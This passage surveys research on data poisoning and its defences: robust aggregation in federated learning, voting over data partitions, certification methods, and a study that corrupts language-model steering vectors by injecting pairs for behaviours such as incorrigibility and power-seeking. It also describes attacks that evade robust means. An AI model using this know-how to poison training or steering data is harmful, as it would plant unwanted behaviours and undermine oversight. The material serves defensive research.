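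The guarantees of such rules weaken as the honest participants' updates differ more. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, measure a rule by a number $\kappa$ (unrelated to the centre above). The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average must be at most $\kappa$ times the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction. If $f$ of $n$ participants are corrupt, $\kappa$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$ for every rule, which is one third when three of 15 participants are corrupt.

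Spectral methods are also hard to apply to large models. They need the direction of greatest variance, and calculating it directly takes time proportional to the cube of the dimension, which is impractical for a network with millions of parameters. In practice, defenders cut each update into short pieces and filter them separately. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, showed that this brings back the problem of the coordinate-wise median, because small errors in many pieces add up. If an attacker can cause the same error in each of 1,000 pieces, the total error, measured as Euclidean distance, is about 32 times as large as the error in one piece.

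In their experiments, with 20% of the updates corrupt, accuracy fell in several cases from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than five points. These attackers could choose their updates freely, which an attacker who can only alter training examples can't do. When there are far fewer updates than parameters, the defender can find the direction of greatest variance faster by using a table of the inner products between updates, but then has too few updates for the spectral guarantee.

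### Poisoned data and arbitrary updates

Corrupt participants may follow the training procedure on poisoned data, or they may send arbitrary updates, which researchers call a Byzantine failure. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) notes that anyone who can send arbitrary updates can imitate poisoned data by calculating the gradients it would produce.

Reproducing a gradient attack with poisoned data is harder. A gradient computed from actual data is constrained by the loss function, which often limits its length and how quickly it changes as the parameters move. The attacker also has to choose the data before training starts, whereas a Byzantine participant can watch the other updates and respond in every round. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless proved that data can reproduce any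 gradient attack in certain systems where each participant trains a personalised model. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi later turned malicious gradients into training examples for neural networks.

A defence against arbitrary updates might seem excessive if the only threat is poisoned data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, found that in one important respect it isn't. They studied a rule in which participants send running averages of their gradients and the server takes a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. With a fraction $f/n$ of the participants corrupt, the final loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

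$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

Here $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest participants' average gradients differ, and $\mu$ measures how quickly the gradient grows as the loss rises above its minimum. The guarantee holds even when attackers send arbitrary updates, and no comparable method can guarantee a better order even when attackers can only poison data.

A few participants may have unusual data because they are corrupt or serve unusual users. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any way of handling them will be wrong in one case.

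Farhadkhani and colleagues also compared corrupting all the data of some participants with corrupting the same fraction of every participant's data. In the second case, if a fraction $b/m$ of each participant's examples is bad, the extra loss is of order $\frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradients within one participant's data. If the differences between participants, $\zeta^2$, are four times as large as $\sigma^2$, corrupting all the data of 10% of the participants does about four times as much damage as corrupting 10% of everyone's data.

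These results concern the loss on the honest participants' data. Boudou and colleagues found that how well the model generalises to new examples also depends on which of the two threats it faces. They measured how much the model's loss can change when a single honest training example changes, since a model that depends heavily on one example may generalise badly. Their server averages the updates from whichever group of $n-f$ participants has updates with the smallest maximum variance in any direction.

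Averaging only a selected group of gradients makes training unstable. Suppose three participants send gradients of $-1$, $0$ and $0.99$, and the server averages the closest two, which gives about $0.5$. If the middle participant has ten examples and one of them changes, its gradient might become $-0.1$. The closest two are now $-1$ and $-0.1$, and their average is $-0.55$, so changing one example has reversed the direction of the update.

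If $f$ of $n$ participants are corrupt and poison their data, the added instability is of order $f/(n-f)$. If they can instead send arbitrary updates and make up at least a third of the participants, it is at least of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$, because they can change their behavior in response to a small change in the honest updates. With seven corrupt participants out of 15, the two expressions are about 0.9 and 2.6.

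Boudou and colleagues proved the gap between arbitrary updates and poisoned data for specially constructed data. In simulations of a one-parameter problem with 15 participants, arbitrary updates also did more harm at smaller corrupt fractions, but it isn't known whether the difference there is more than a constant factor. Cryptographic proofs could reduce the threat of arbitrary updates to that of poisoned data by showing that each update comes from data a participant committed to in advance, but they can't show that the data hasn't been poisoned.

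### When the plain mean does better

Robust rules discount unusual updates, which can be a mistake when participants have different data. Suppose nine honest participants each send an update of length 1 in a different coordinate, as if each had examples of only one class. A tenth, corrupt participant sends an update of length 1 in another coordinate. Every coordinate then contains one nonzero value and nine zeros. The coordinate-wise median is zero everywhere, and so is a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end, so the model learns nothing. Both results are a distance of 0.33 from the honest average. The plain mean keeps a tenth of every update and is 0.11 from the honest average.

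Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved a general version of this for label flips. A participant who changes only labels can't make the gradient arbitrarily large, because the features stay the same. Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned participant's gradient and the honest average, and $\xi$ the largest such distance for an honest participant. If a fraction $\delta$ of the participants has poisoned labels, the remaining error, measured as a squared gradient norm, is of order $\delta^2A^2$ for the plain mean. For a robust rule it is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$, where $\rho$ depends on the rule and is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1.

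When participants' data differs enough, $A$ is of the same order as $\xi$. The plain mean then has the best possible order of error. The table gives the bounds in units of $\xi^2$, leaving out constant factors, so it shows how they grow, not the exact errors:

| Rule | Order of error | 10% of participants poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\delta^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.02 | 0.56 |
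| FABA (repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average) | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.02 | 9 |
| Centred clipping (shortens distant updates) | $\delta$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Peng and colleagues tested these rules with ten participants, one of which had flipped labels. In one attack, the poisoned participant relabelled each digit $b$ as $9-b$. In another, it used the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability.

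When each participant had examples of only one class, the plain mean was the most accurate rule for a linear classifier and a small neural network on handwritten digits, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean failed on both neural networks. All the rules were less accurate than training without an attack, probably in part because no other participant had correct examples of the poisoned participant's class.

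The ranking changed when the participants' data was more alike. When the digits were divided evenly at random, the linear classifier was clearly less accurate with the plain mean than with the robust rules, while the two kinds of network mostly did well with every rule. When the data differed moderately between participants, the linear classifier was most accurate with FABA and with LFighter, a defence designed for label flips.

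The theory for the plain mean covers only label flips. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes features and labels together while keeping the poisoned participants' updates close to honest ones, so a robust rule has more trouble identifying them. If participants can send arbitrary updates or use features of any size, $A$ has no limit, and a single participant can again move the plain mean anywhere.

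## Training on separate parts of the data and voting

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) limit how many models each corrupted example can reach. They divide the training set into $k$ separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every test input. An inserted example lands in only one part, so it can affect only one model's vote, however extreme its features and whatever its label.

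The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$, the number of parts. With 250 parts, a picture whose pixels sum to 1,000,007 goes to part 7. If the parts were instead equal pieces of a sorted list, one inserted picture could move many others into new parts. Training must also be repeatable, so they fix the order of the examples and the random seed. Otherwise a model's vote could change even though its data had not.

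### From a lead to a certificate

Suppose 160 models vote that an email is spam and 60 vote that it is legitimate. Adding or removing one training email changes one part of the data. At worst, the model trained on that part switches from spam to legitimate, which cuts the lead of 100 by two. Spam still leads by two votes after 49 such switches, but a 50th ties the vote, and the result then depends on the rule for ties.

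In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction survives any

$$r \le \left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than $k/2$ changes. The argument also works in reverse. If the training set already contains 49 planted emails, training without them would have given the same verdict.

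Altering an email's features is equivalent to removing the old version and adding a new one, which the rule may assign to a different part. One altered email can therefore change two votes, so a lead of 100 votes protects against only 24 or 25 altered emails. If the rule ignores labels, an email whose label is flipped stays in its part and can change only one vote.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says the certificate also covers backdoors if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

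### What splitting costs

Splitting the data into more parts raises the maximum number of changes the vote can be certified to withstand, but leaves each model with less data. If only the labels are at risk, the models can share what they learn from the inputs. Levine and Feizi train one network on all the pictures without labels, then train a small classifier for each part on the network's features and that part's labels.

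The certified number in the table is the number of changes at which half of all test pictures are still correctly classified and certified. These changes are insertions and deletions under "any change" and label flips under "labels only".

| Dataset and threat | Parts | Examples per part | Certified changes | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, any change | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
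| Digits, any change | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 1,000 | 50 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

The vote is more accurate than a typical single model because the models make different mistakes. But on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training reaches about 95% accuracy, protecting against any kind of change lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points and certifies predictions against only nine insertions or deletions. Altering a picture counts as one deletion and one insertion, so this covers four altered pictures out of 50,000. The clean-label attacks described earlier typically altered 500.

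These counts let the attacker spend every change on a single test picture. Changing many predictions at once may take more poison.

Splitting works even less well when labels are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) study networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. In a standard dataset with seven classes, dividing the labels into 281 parts left about four labels per part. With only 80 parts, accuracy had already fallen to about 40%, from 79% without splitting.

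To remedy this, they generate extra labels within each part by spreading the known labels to neighbouring nodes, training a network on the result and adopting its most confident predictions as further labels. A flipped label may produce several wrong ones, but they all stay in the same part, so the certificate still holds. The researchers also split the graph's links, which lets them certify against a combined number of label flips and added or deleted links. The node features must be trustworthy, because the rule uses them to assign labels and links to parts.

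### Smoothing over random label flips

An earlier certificate against label flips takes the vote over random changes to the labels instead of over parts of the data. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, imagine flipping every training label with probability $q$, training a classifier, and repeating this endlessly. If a share $p$ of these classifiers agrees on one of two classes, the majority survives any

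$$r \le \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

flips chosen by an attacker. The random flips hide the chosen ones, because two training sets that differ in a few labels produce nearly the same mixture of noisy versions.

With 99% agreement, the certificate covers no label flips when $q = 10\%$ and 19 when $q = 40\%$. Heavier noise therefore gives larger certificates, but by the earlier calculation, flipping 40% of the labels also makes a learner need about 25 times as much data.

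Training thousands of classifiers would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use linear least squares, which lets them bound $p$ with a formula. On the pictures of dogs and fish, their classifier kept 81.3% certified accuracy against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. On CIFAR-10, the method certified a median of 175 flips, fewer than half as many as voting over 1,000 parts.

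### The lethal dose conjecture

The number of parts a defender can use depends on how many examples each model needs. If $n$ examples are enough, a training set of $N$ examples provides $N/n$ useful parts. If the winning class leads by a share $m$ of the votes, the result withstands about $mN/(2n)$ changes.

Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a given input reliably. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that an attacker who knows the clean distribution, and can insert and remove examples in a training set of size $N$, needs only on the order of $N/n$ changes to reduce any learner to guessing on that input. No defence could then tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ changes. The intuition is that once one example in $n$ is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from contains one poisoned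 example on average.

The paper gives proofs for three simplified problems:

- **Naming clusters.** The features already separate $k$ equally common classes perfectly, and the learner only has to match clusters to names. It needs about $k$ examples, and corrupting a share of order $1/k$ defeats it.
- **Memorising.** There are $m$ unrelated inputs, each with its own label. The learner needs about $m$ examples, and a share of order $1/m$ defeats it.
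- **Normally distributed classes.** There are $k$ classes with unknown centres. The learner needs at least about $k/\Delta$ examples, and a share of order $\Delta/k$ defeats it, where $\Delta$ is small if the input is almost equally far from the two nearest centres.

The first case may explain a result by Levine and Feizi. On handwritten 1s and 7s, a specialised version of their method certified every correctly classified picture against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, or 46%. The pictures probably separate into two groups almost without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which digit.

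The third proof has a gap, because it shows only that the learner needs *at least* $k/\Delta$ examples. When two centres are nearly tied, it needs many more. Telling whether the mean of a normal distribution lies 0.01 standard deviations above or below a threshold takes on the order of 10,000 clean examples, so the conjecture puts the lethal share at around 0.01%. But moving the median that far takes about 0.8%, by the earlier formula. At a distance of 0.001, the two shares are about 0.0001% and 0.08%. The ratio between them keeps growing as the distance shrinks, so no constant factor can make up the difference. In close cases, a defence that uses the geometry of the data can apparently withstand far more poison than $N/n$.

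Suya and colleagues also point out that $n$ is usually unknown in practice, and that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about attackers who only insert examples and aim to lower overall accuracy.

The conjecture's practical advice is better supported, since a learner that needs less data allows the data to be split into more parts at the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained the models on more varied distortions of the same pictures. The models then matched the earlier accuracy with about half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third on traffic signs. The number of certified changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the signs.

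### Counting the flips each network can take

The voting certificate assumes that one corrupted example can change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption for label flips. They calculate how many flips in each model's part of the data would make it vote for each class, then find the combination of votes that changes the result with the fewest flips.

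Suppose ten models vote seven to three, and a tie would keep the original winner. An attacker has to switch three votes to change the result. The ordinary certificate assumes that one flipped label can switch a vote, so it covers two flips. If switching any of the seven votes takes at least 20 flips, the attacker needs at least 60, and a certificate that accounts for this covers 59.

The researchers prove that they can find the combination of votes that requires the least poisoning by checking how much each rival class needs to overtake the current winner, ignoring the other classes. A computer can do this quickly, without searching every possible set of votes.

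Counting the flips for a single model is harder, and Gupta and colleagues proved a similar problem NP-complete even for linear classifiers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore use infinitely wide networks, whose training is equivalent to a simpler method based on fixed similarities between examples. With squared error, or with a hinge loss and strong regularisation, the prediction becomes a sum of the training labels with fixed weights. The attack that needs the fewest flips is then the one described earlier, which flips the labels with the largest contributions first.

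On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts certified a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. On handwritten digits, 12 parts certified 356 flips and 1,200 parts certified only 82. Splitting can therefore waste robustness that the models already have. With weak regularisation, however, using more parts helped.

The 26.5% gain is over voting with the same kind of network. Levine and Feizi had already certified 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, so the advantage of using ten parts is training far fewer models rather than certifying more flips. A single network trained on all the data certified some pictures against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while a vote over 1,000 parts can't certify more than 500.

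The certificate is exact only for an unsplit network of infinite width. For networks of ordinary width, it is an approximation that improves with width. The certificate also assumes that nobody has poisoned the pictures that the shared features come from.

### Certificates that cover features as well

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) certifies ordinary training without splitting the data. It writes the attacker's possible changes, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. If the starting weights and the order of examples are fixed, the solution gives the worst possible attack and an exact certificate, for changes to features and labels.

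Proving that an attack is the worst possible takes a lot of computation. Sosnin and colleagues tested linear models on 80 to 320 training examples and gave the solver an hour for each problem. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped at most five labels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) scales better because it only tracks a range that must contain the parameters after each training step, but these ranges can become too wide to be useful. On the small datasets used by Sosnin and colleagues, methods that track such ranges certified an accuracy of 0%.

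Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply voting to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples of software tool calls into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to change the result of the vote to a different valid tool call. Voting produced the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies in turn on one processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds.

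All the copies start from the same pre-trained model, so poisoned pre-training data could affect every vote. The certificate does not cover this kind of poisoning.

Voting can also help beyond its certified range. Ghitu and Wicker split data on which answers people preferred into 20 parts, so simple voting could certify against at most ten changes. They poisoned 10% of the data. In the case where the attack worked best against a single model, it succeeded 49% of the time against that model but only 6% against the vote.

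Certifying pre-training itself against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would require far more splitting, into at least 500 parts even if all the models agree. For their largest model, each part would contain about 520 million tokens, enough for a model with only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of text to parameters.

Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Protecting the vote against that many replaced images would require at least 160,000 parts of 2,500 images each, because each replacement counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Assigning images to parts by web address would halve the number of parts required, since someone who buys an expired domain can change the picture but not the address in the list.

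## All three corruptions tested on language-model steering

Researchers have mostly tested random noise, wrong labels and targeted shifts in separate experiments, with different models and learning methods. Anderson and colleagues tested all three on the same learned vector, which developers add to a language model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. This vector is the difference between two averages, so the simple mixture formula applies to it, and the formula's predictions can be compared with the results.

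### How contrastive steering works

Each layer of a language model represents every word fragment in a text as a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations. In contrastive steering, a developer looks for a direction among these vectors that corresponds to a trait, such as wordiness. The developer starts with pairs of answers in which both answers respond to the same prompt but only one shows the trait.

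1. Run the model on every answer and record the activations at one chosen layer.
2. Average the activations of the answers with the trait, and separately those of the answers without it.
3. Subtract the second average from the first to get the steering vector.
4. While the model writes, add the steering vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to its activations at that layer.

A strength of 1 typically brings out the trait and a strength of $-1$ suppresses it. The model's own weights stay the same.

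Anyone can download pairs that someone else prepared. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a page by a co-author of the corruption study, offers sets of about 1,000 pairs each for conciseness, positivity and formality. Programs often generate such pairs, and Anderson and colleagues warn that people have not always reviewed or protected them.

### The experiment

The experiments used three open models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). The six behaviours came from test questions published by the AI company Anthropic: coordinating with other AI systems, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, trying to survive, and resisting correction (incorrigibility). Each behaviour had 1,000 pairs, 800 for calculating the steering vector and 200 for testing it.

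The researchers corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs in three ways:

- **Random text.** They replaced the activations of both answers with those of strings of random characters, matched in length to the real answers.
- **Swapped labels.** They exchanged the answers with and without the trait.
- **Another behaviour.** They replaced pairs with pairs for one of the other five behaviours, which is a targeted shift.

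They repeated every test three times with different random choices. For each model and behaviour, they chose the strength $\alpha$ using the clean vector and kept it fixed, so a shorter vector meant weaker steering. Their main measure was the model's average preference for the answer with the trait, calculated as a difference in logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities.

### What the mixture formula predicts

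The mixture formula, $(1-\varepsilon)v + \varepsilon u$, combines the clean vector $v$ with the vector $u$ from the corrupted pairs. As in the email example, $u$ is about zero for random text and $-v$ for swapped labels. For pairs that show another behaviour, $u$ is that behaviour's steering vector.

The result then depends on the angle between the two behaviours' vectors. Anderson and colleagues measured it by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and $-1$ for opposite ones. In Llama, the cosine was $-0.67$ between coordinating with other AIs and incorrigibility, $-0.12$ between preferring immediate rewards and seeking power, and $0.77$ between seeking power and seeking wealth. The table gives the predictions for these pairs of behaviours, assuming that all the clean vectors are equally long:

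| Corrupted pairs | Length along clean vector, 20% corrupted | Same, 40% corrupted | Rotation, 20% corrupted | Same, 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 80% | 60% | 0° | 0° |
| Swapped labels | 60% | 20% | 0° | 0° |
| Another behaviour, cosine −0.67 | 67% | 33% | 13° | 42° |
| Another behaviour, cosine −0.12 | 78% | 55% | 14° | 36° |
| Another behaviour, cosine 0.77 | 95% | 91% | 8° | 16° |

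The measured vectors followed this pattern. Random text shortened the vector and swapped labels shortened it much more, but both left its angle almost unchanged. Pairs for another behaviour changed the vector's length and turned it toward that behaviour's own vector.

Swaps rotated the vector somewhat less than expected, given that heavy swapping shortens the vector and so makes sampling error count for more. This may be because the two answers in a pair share a prompt, so the differences between them largely agree from pair to pair. If each difference deviates from the average difference by about the length of that average, swapping 40% of 800 pairs should tilt the vector by about 10 degrees. If the deviations were three times as long, it would tilt by about 27 degrees.

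*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 behaviours in one 7-billion-parameter model and found that steering is more reliable when these differences agree. Anderson and colleagues chose behaviours that were easy to steer, so their vectors probably had unusually little sampling error. For behaviours that are harder to steer, wrong labels might rotate the vector as well as shorten it.

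### How much corruption steering tolerates

Steering mostly still worked when any of the three corruptions affected no more than 10% to 20% of the pairs. Random text had little effect on most behaviours even beyond that. Swapping the labels of more than 20% of the pairs clearly weakened steering for most behaviours. At that level, the formula predicts a vector less than 60% of its original length. Data for another behaviour did the most damage overall.

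The vector's direction doesn't have to be exact. In a preliminary test, the researchers inserted artificial activations directly, without using text. These activations made up 30% of the data and were chosen to rotate the vector by a set angle in a random direction. Steering got weaker as the angle grew, but the results varied widely between repeats, and some rotated vectors steered better than the clean one. Braun's results also suggest that the direction can vary somewhat, since seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well.

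Injecting a behaviour that pointed away from the intended one weakened the intended behaviour and raised the score for the injected one. The score may have risen only because the vector suppressed the injected behaviour less. For example, the clean vector for coordinating with other AIs has a component of $-0.67$ along the incorrigibility vector, so steering toward coordination also suppresses incorrigibility. By the formula, this component shrinks to $-0.34$ when 20% of the pairs are injected and to about zero at 40%. At 40%, the poison would have removed a useful side effect without promoting incorrigibility. For nearly unrelated behaviours, such as preferring immediate rewards and seeking power, injecting 40% moves the component from $-0.12$ to $+0.33$, so the vector would promote the injected behaviour.

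When the injected behaviour was related to the intended one, the changes were smaller and less consistent, as expected from the last row of the table. The injected data sometimes improved the intended behaviour, perhaps because the vector captured something common to both, but the injected behaviour still got stronger. Anderson and colleagues point out that a developer might not notice this, because steering toward the intended behaviour still works.

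In a minority of cases on the two larger models, the injected behaviour did not appear. When the researchers mixed incorrigibility data into the coordination data for Mistral and OLMo, coordination weakened about as much as it had in Llama, but incorrigibility did not increase. They suggest that the models differ in which steering vectors work. Another possibility is that these two models already accepted correction very readily without steering. If the clean vector could hardly reduce incorrigibility, losing that effect would make little difference.

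Two other measures of behaviour gave broadly similar results. One counted how often the model chose the answer with the trait. In the other, a second language model rated free-form answers from 0 to 10, and these ratings were noisier.

General ability barely changed on TinyMMLU, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. With so few questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the test rules out a collapse but could miss a small loss.

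### What the Lee–Valiant mean repairs

Anderson and colleagues then replaced both ordinary averages with the Lee–Valiant mean, which limits the influence of examples far from a preliminary centre. This made almost no difference on clean data. With random text at up to 30% corruption, steering was indistinguishable from steering with the clean pairs alone. With swapped labels, it came close to that result except at 40% corruption. The robust mean helped there mainly by restoring some of the vector's length, while the angle stayed about the same as with ordinary averages.

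A short calculation shows why swaps get harder to remove as they become more common. Let $D$ be the distance between the average activations with and without the trait. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is swapped, the centre of each class moves by $\varepsilon D$ toward the other class. Correctly labelled examples are then centred at a distance $\varepsilon D$ from it and swapped ones at $(1-\varepsilon)D$. If both groups are equally spread out, the average squared distances differ by

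$$(1-\varepsilon)^2D^2 - \varepsilon^2D^2 = (1-2\varepsilon)D^2.$$

This gap is $0.6D^2$ at 20% corruption but only $0.2D^2$ at 40%. The ordinary variation between examples can then easily hide it.

Developers may not need a robust mean against swaps, since they can retune the steering strength instead. At 40% corruption, the strength would have to be about five times as high, and they would need correctly labelled test questions to find the right value.

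The robust mean also worked well against behaviours that pointed away from the intended one. In Llama, it usually brought both the intended and the injected behaviour close to what the clean vector produced.

The Lee–Valiant mean was much less reliable when the two behaviours were similar. In the clearest failure, the researchers mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, and the Lee–Valiant mean gave a vector closer to the power-seeking one than the ordinary mean did. According to Anderson and colleagues, it had wrongly treated the wealth-seeking examples as the outliers.

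The same distance calculation suggests how this can happen. Let $B$ be the distance between the average activations of the clean and injected examples in one class. If both groups are equally spread out, the injected examples are farther from the centre by $(1-2\varepsilon)B^2$ in average squared distance. If the clean examples are more spread out and the extra spread adds more than this amount, the clean examples are farther away on average. That is more likely when the behaviours resemble each other, because $B$ is then probably small. If 30% of the examples are injected and a filter drops the farthest 30%, all of them clean, the injected share of the remaining data rises from 30% to 43%.

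In most tests with similar behaviours, the Lee–Valiant mean still reduced the effect of the injected behaviour, but it often slightly weakened the intended one too.

### Why other robust means found no outliers

The researchers also tried median of means, quantum entropy scoring and pruning one coordinate at a time. None worked as well as the Lee–Valiant mean, and most gave almost the same steering as the ordinary mean. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers to remove.

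This was unexpected, because it had worked very well on similar data. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences in which "field" means a piece of land, replaced up to 45% of them with sentences in which it means a branch of study, and estimated the average activation for the land meaning. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the average of the uncorrupted sentences in all four language models they tried, and the Lee–Valiant mean did so in three. When they mixed dog pictures into a set of cat pictures and averaged the features from an image network, quantum entropy scoring again did well, but the Lee–Valiant mean did not stand out. The best robust mean depends on the data, so a developer can't safely choose one based on how it performed on other data.

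Anderson and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures on steering data. The first is that the data has more dimensions than examples. With 800 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the corrected threshold for quantum entropy scoring allows the variance in one direction to reach about 13 times the average, and a moderate shift could easily stay below that. With ten times as many examples, the threshold would be about 3 times the average.

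With larger versions of the datasets, containing 8,068 training pairs, the results varied less between repeats, but the corruption did about as much harm as before. The mixture formula predicts this because it depends on the fraction of data corrupted, not on the size of the dataset. The Lee–Valiant mean again repaired part of the damage. A shortage of examples therefore does not fully explain the harm.

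The second explanation is that these methods wrongly assume that clean activations are normally distributed. But on the "field" sentences, the same error caused quantum entropy scoring to keep discarding good examples until Anderson and Phillips made it stop after removing a set share of the data. Non-normal data can evidently make a filter remove too much, but that doesn't explain why the filter removed nothing here.

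Another method was to subtract the two answers in each pair first, then take a robust mean of the differences. The order makes no difference with the ordinary mean, but with the robust means, subtracting first usually removed less of the corruption. This may be because subtraction also cancels the subject of the prompt, which is one of the clearest signs that a pair belongs to a different behaviour.

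### Skewed data without an attacker

A targeted shift can also arise by accident, even when every example is correct. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Each concept had two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group of related topics. The examples with and without the concept came from different prompts, so a shared topic would not cancel out as it would in matched pairs.

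The steering vector was the target concept's average minus the average of all the concepts' averages. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine with the direction of the overrepresented topic was 0.849, so its component along that direction was about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. The steering score, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

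To remove the topic, Xenos and colleagues project the vector onto a small set of directions. They choose directions in which the target concept's examples lie far from the common centre but the other concepts' examples, on average, do not. Examples of many concepts differ by topic, so the projection tends to discard topic directions without needing topic labels.

After projection, the cosine with the topic direction was 0.071. The score was 0.543, which is 88% of what the same method achieved with the natural mix. Deleting the topic direction outright gave a score of 0.583, but this requires knowing the direction.

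This projection may not work against an attacker. Unlike a spectral filter, it favours directions in which only the target concept varies. An attacker who injects examples of a behaviour that none of the comparison concepts involve adds that kind of variation, and the projection could keep it.

Skew can come from the answers as well as the topics. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector built from a model's successes and failures at recognising contradictions between sentences. The model had answered "contradiction" in almost every success and "entailment" (one sentence follows from the other) in almost every failure. The difference between the average success and the average failure therefore mostly captured which word the model said, not how well it reasoned. Proposed remedies include balancing the answers across successes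 and failures, and removing the directions that correspond to the answer words.

### Larger models and attackers who adapt

The three models in the corruption study are small, and the main tests ask them to choose between two answers, so the tolerance of 10% to 20% may not carry over to larger models or more complicated behaviours. Earlier steering studies had mostly reported results for only a few models. *Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found substantial variation.

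The tests also favoured the defence. The injected pairs were ordinary examples of another behaviour, and nobody had selected or rewritten them to evade the Lee–Valiant mean. Anderson and Phillips also normally set each method to the true corrupted fraction. A developer would have to guess this number, and guessing too high would discard more clean examples.

An attacker who knows the defence could choose examples that lie close to the clean ones but all shift the vector in the same direction, like the hidden cluster in the earlier tests on artificial data. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* describes an attack that makes small edits throughout the steering texts, turning the vector in a harmful direction while keeping its intended effect. Robust mean estimators rely on most examples being clean, which may not hold when the edits are spread so widely.
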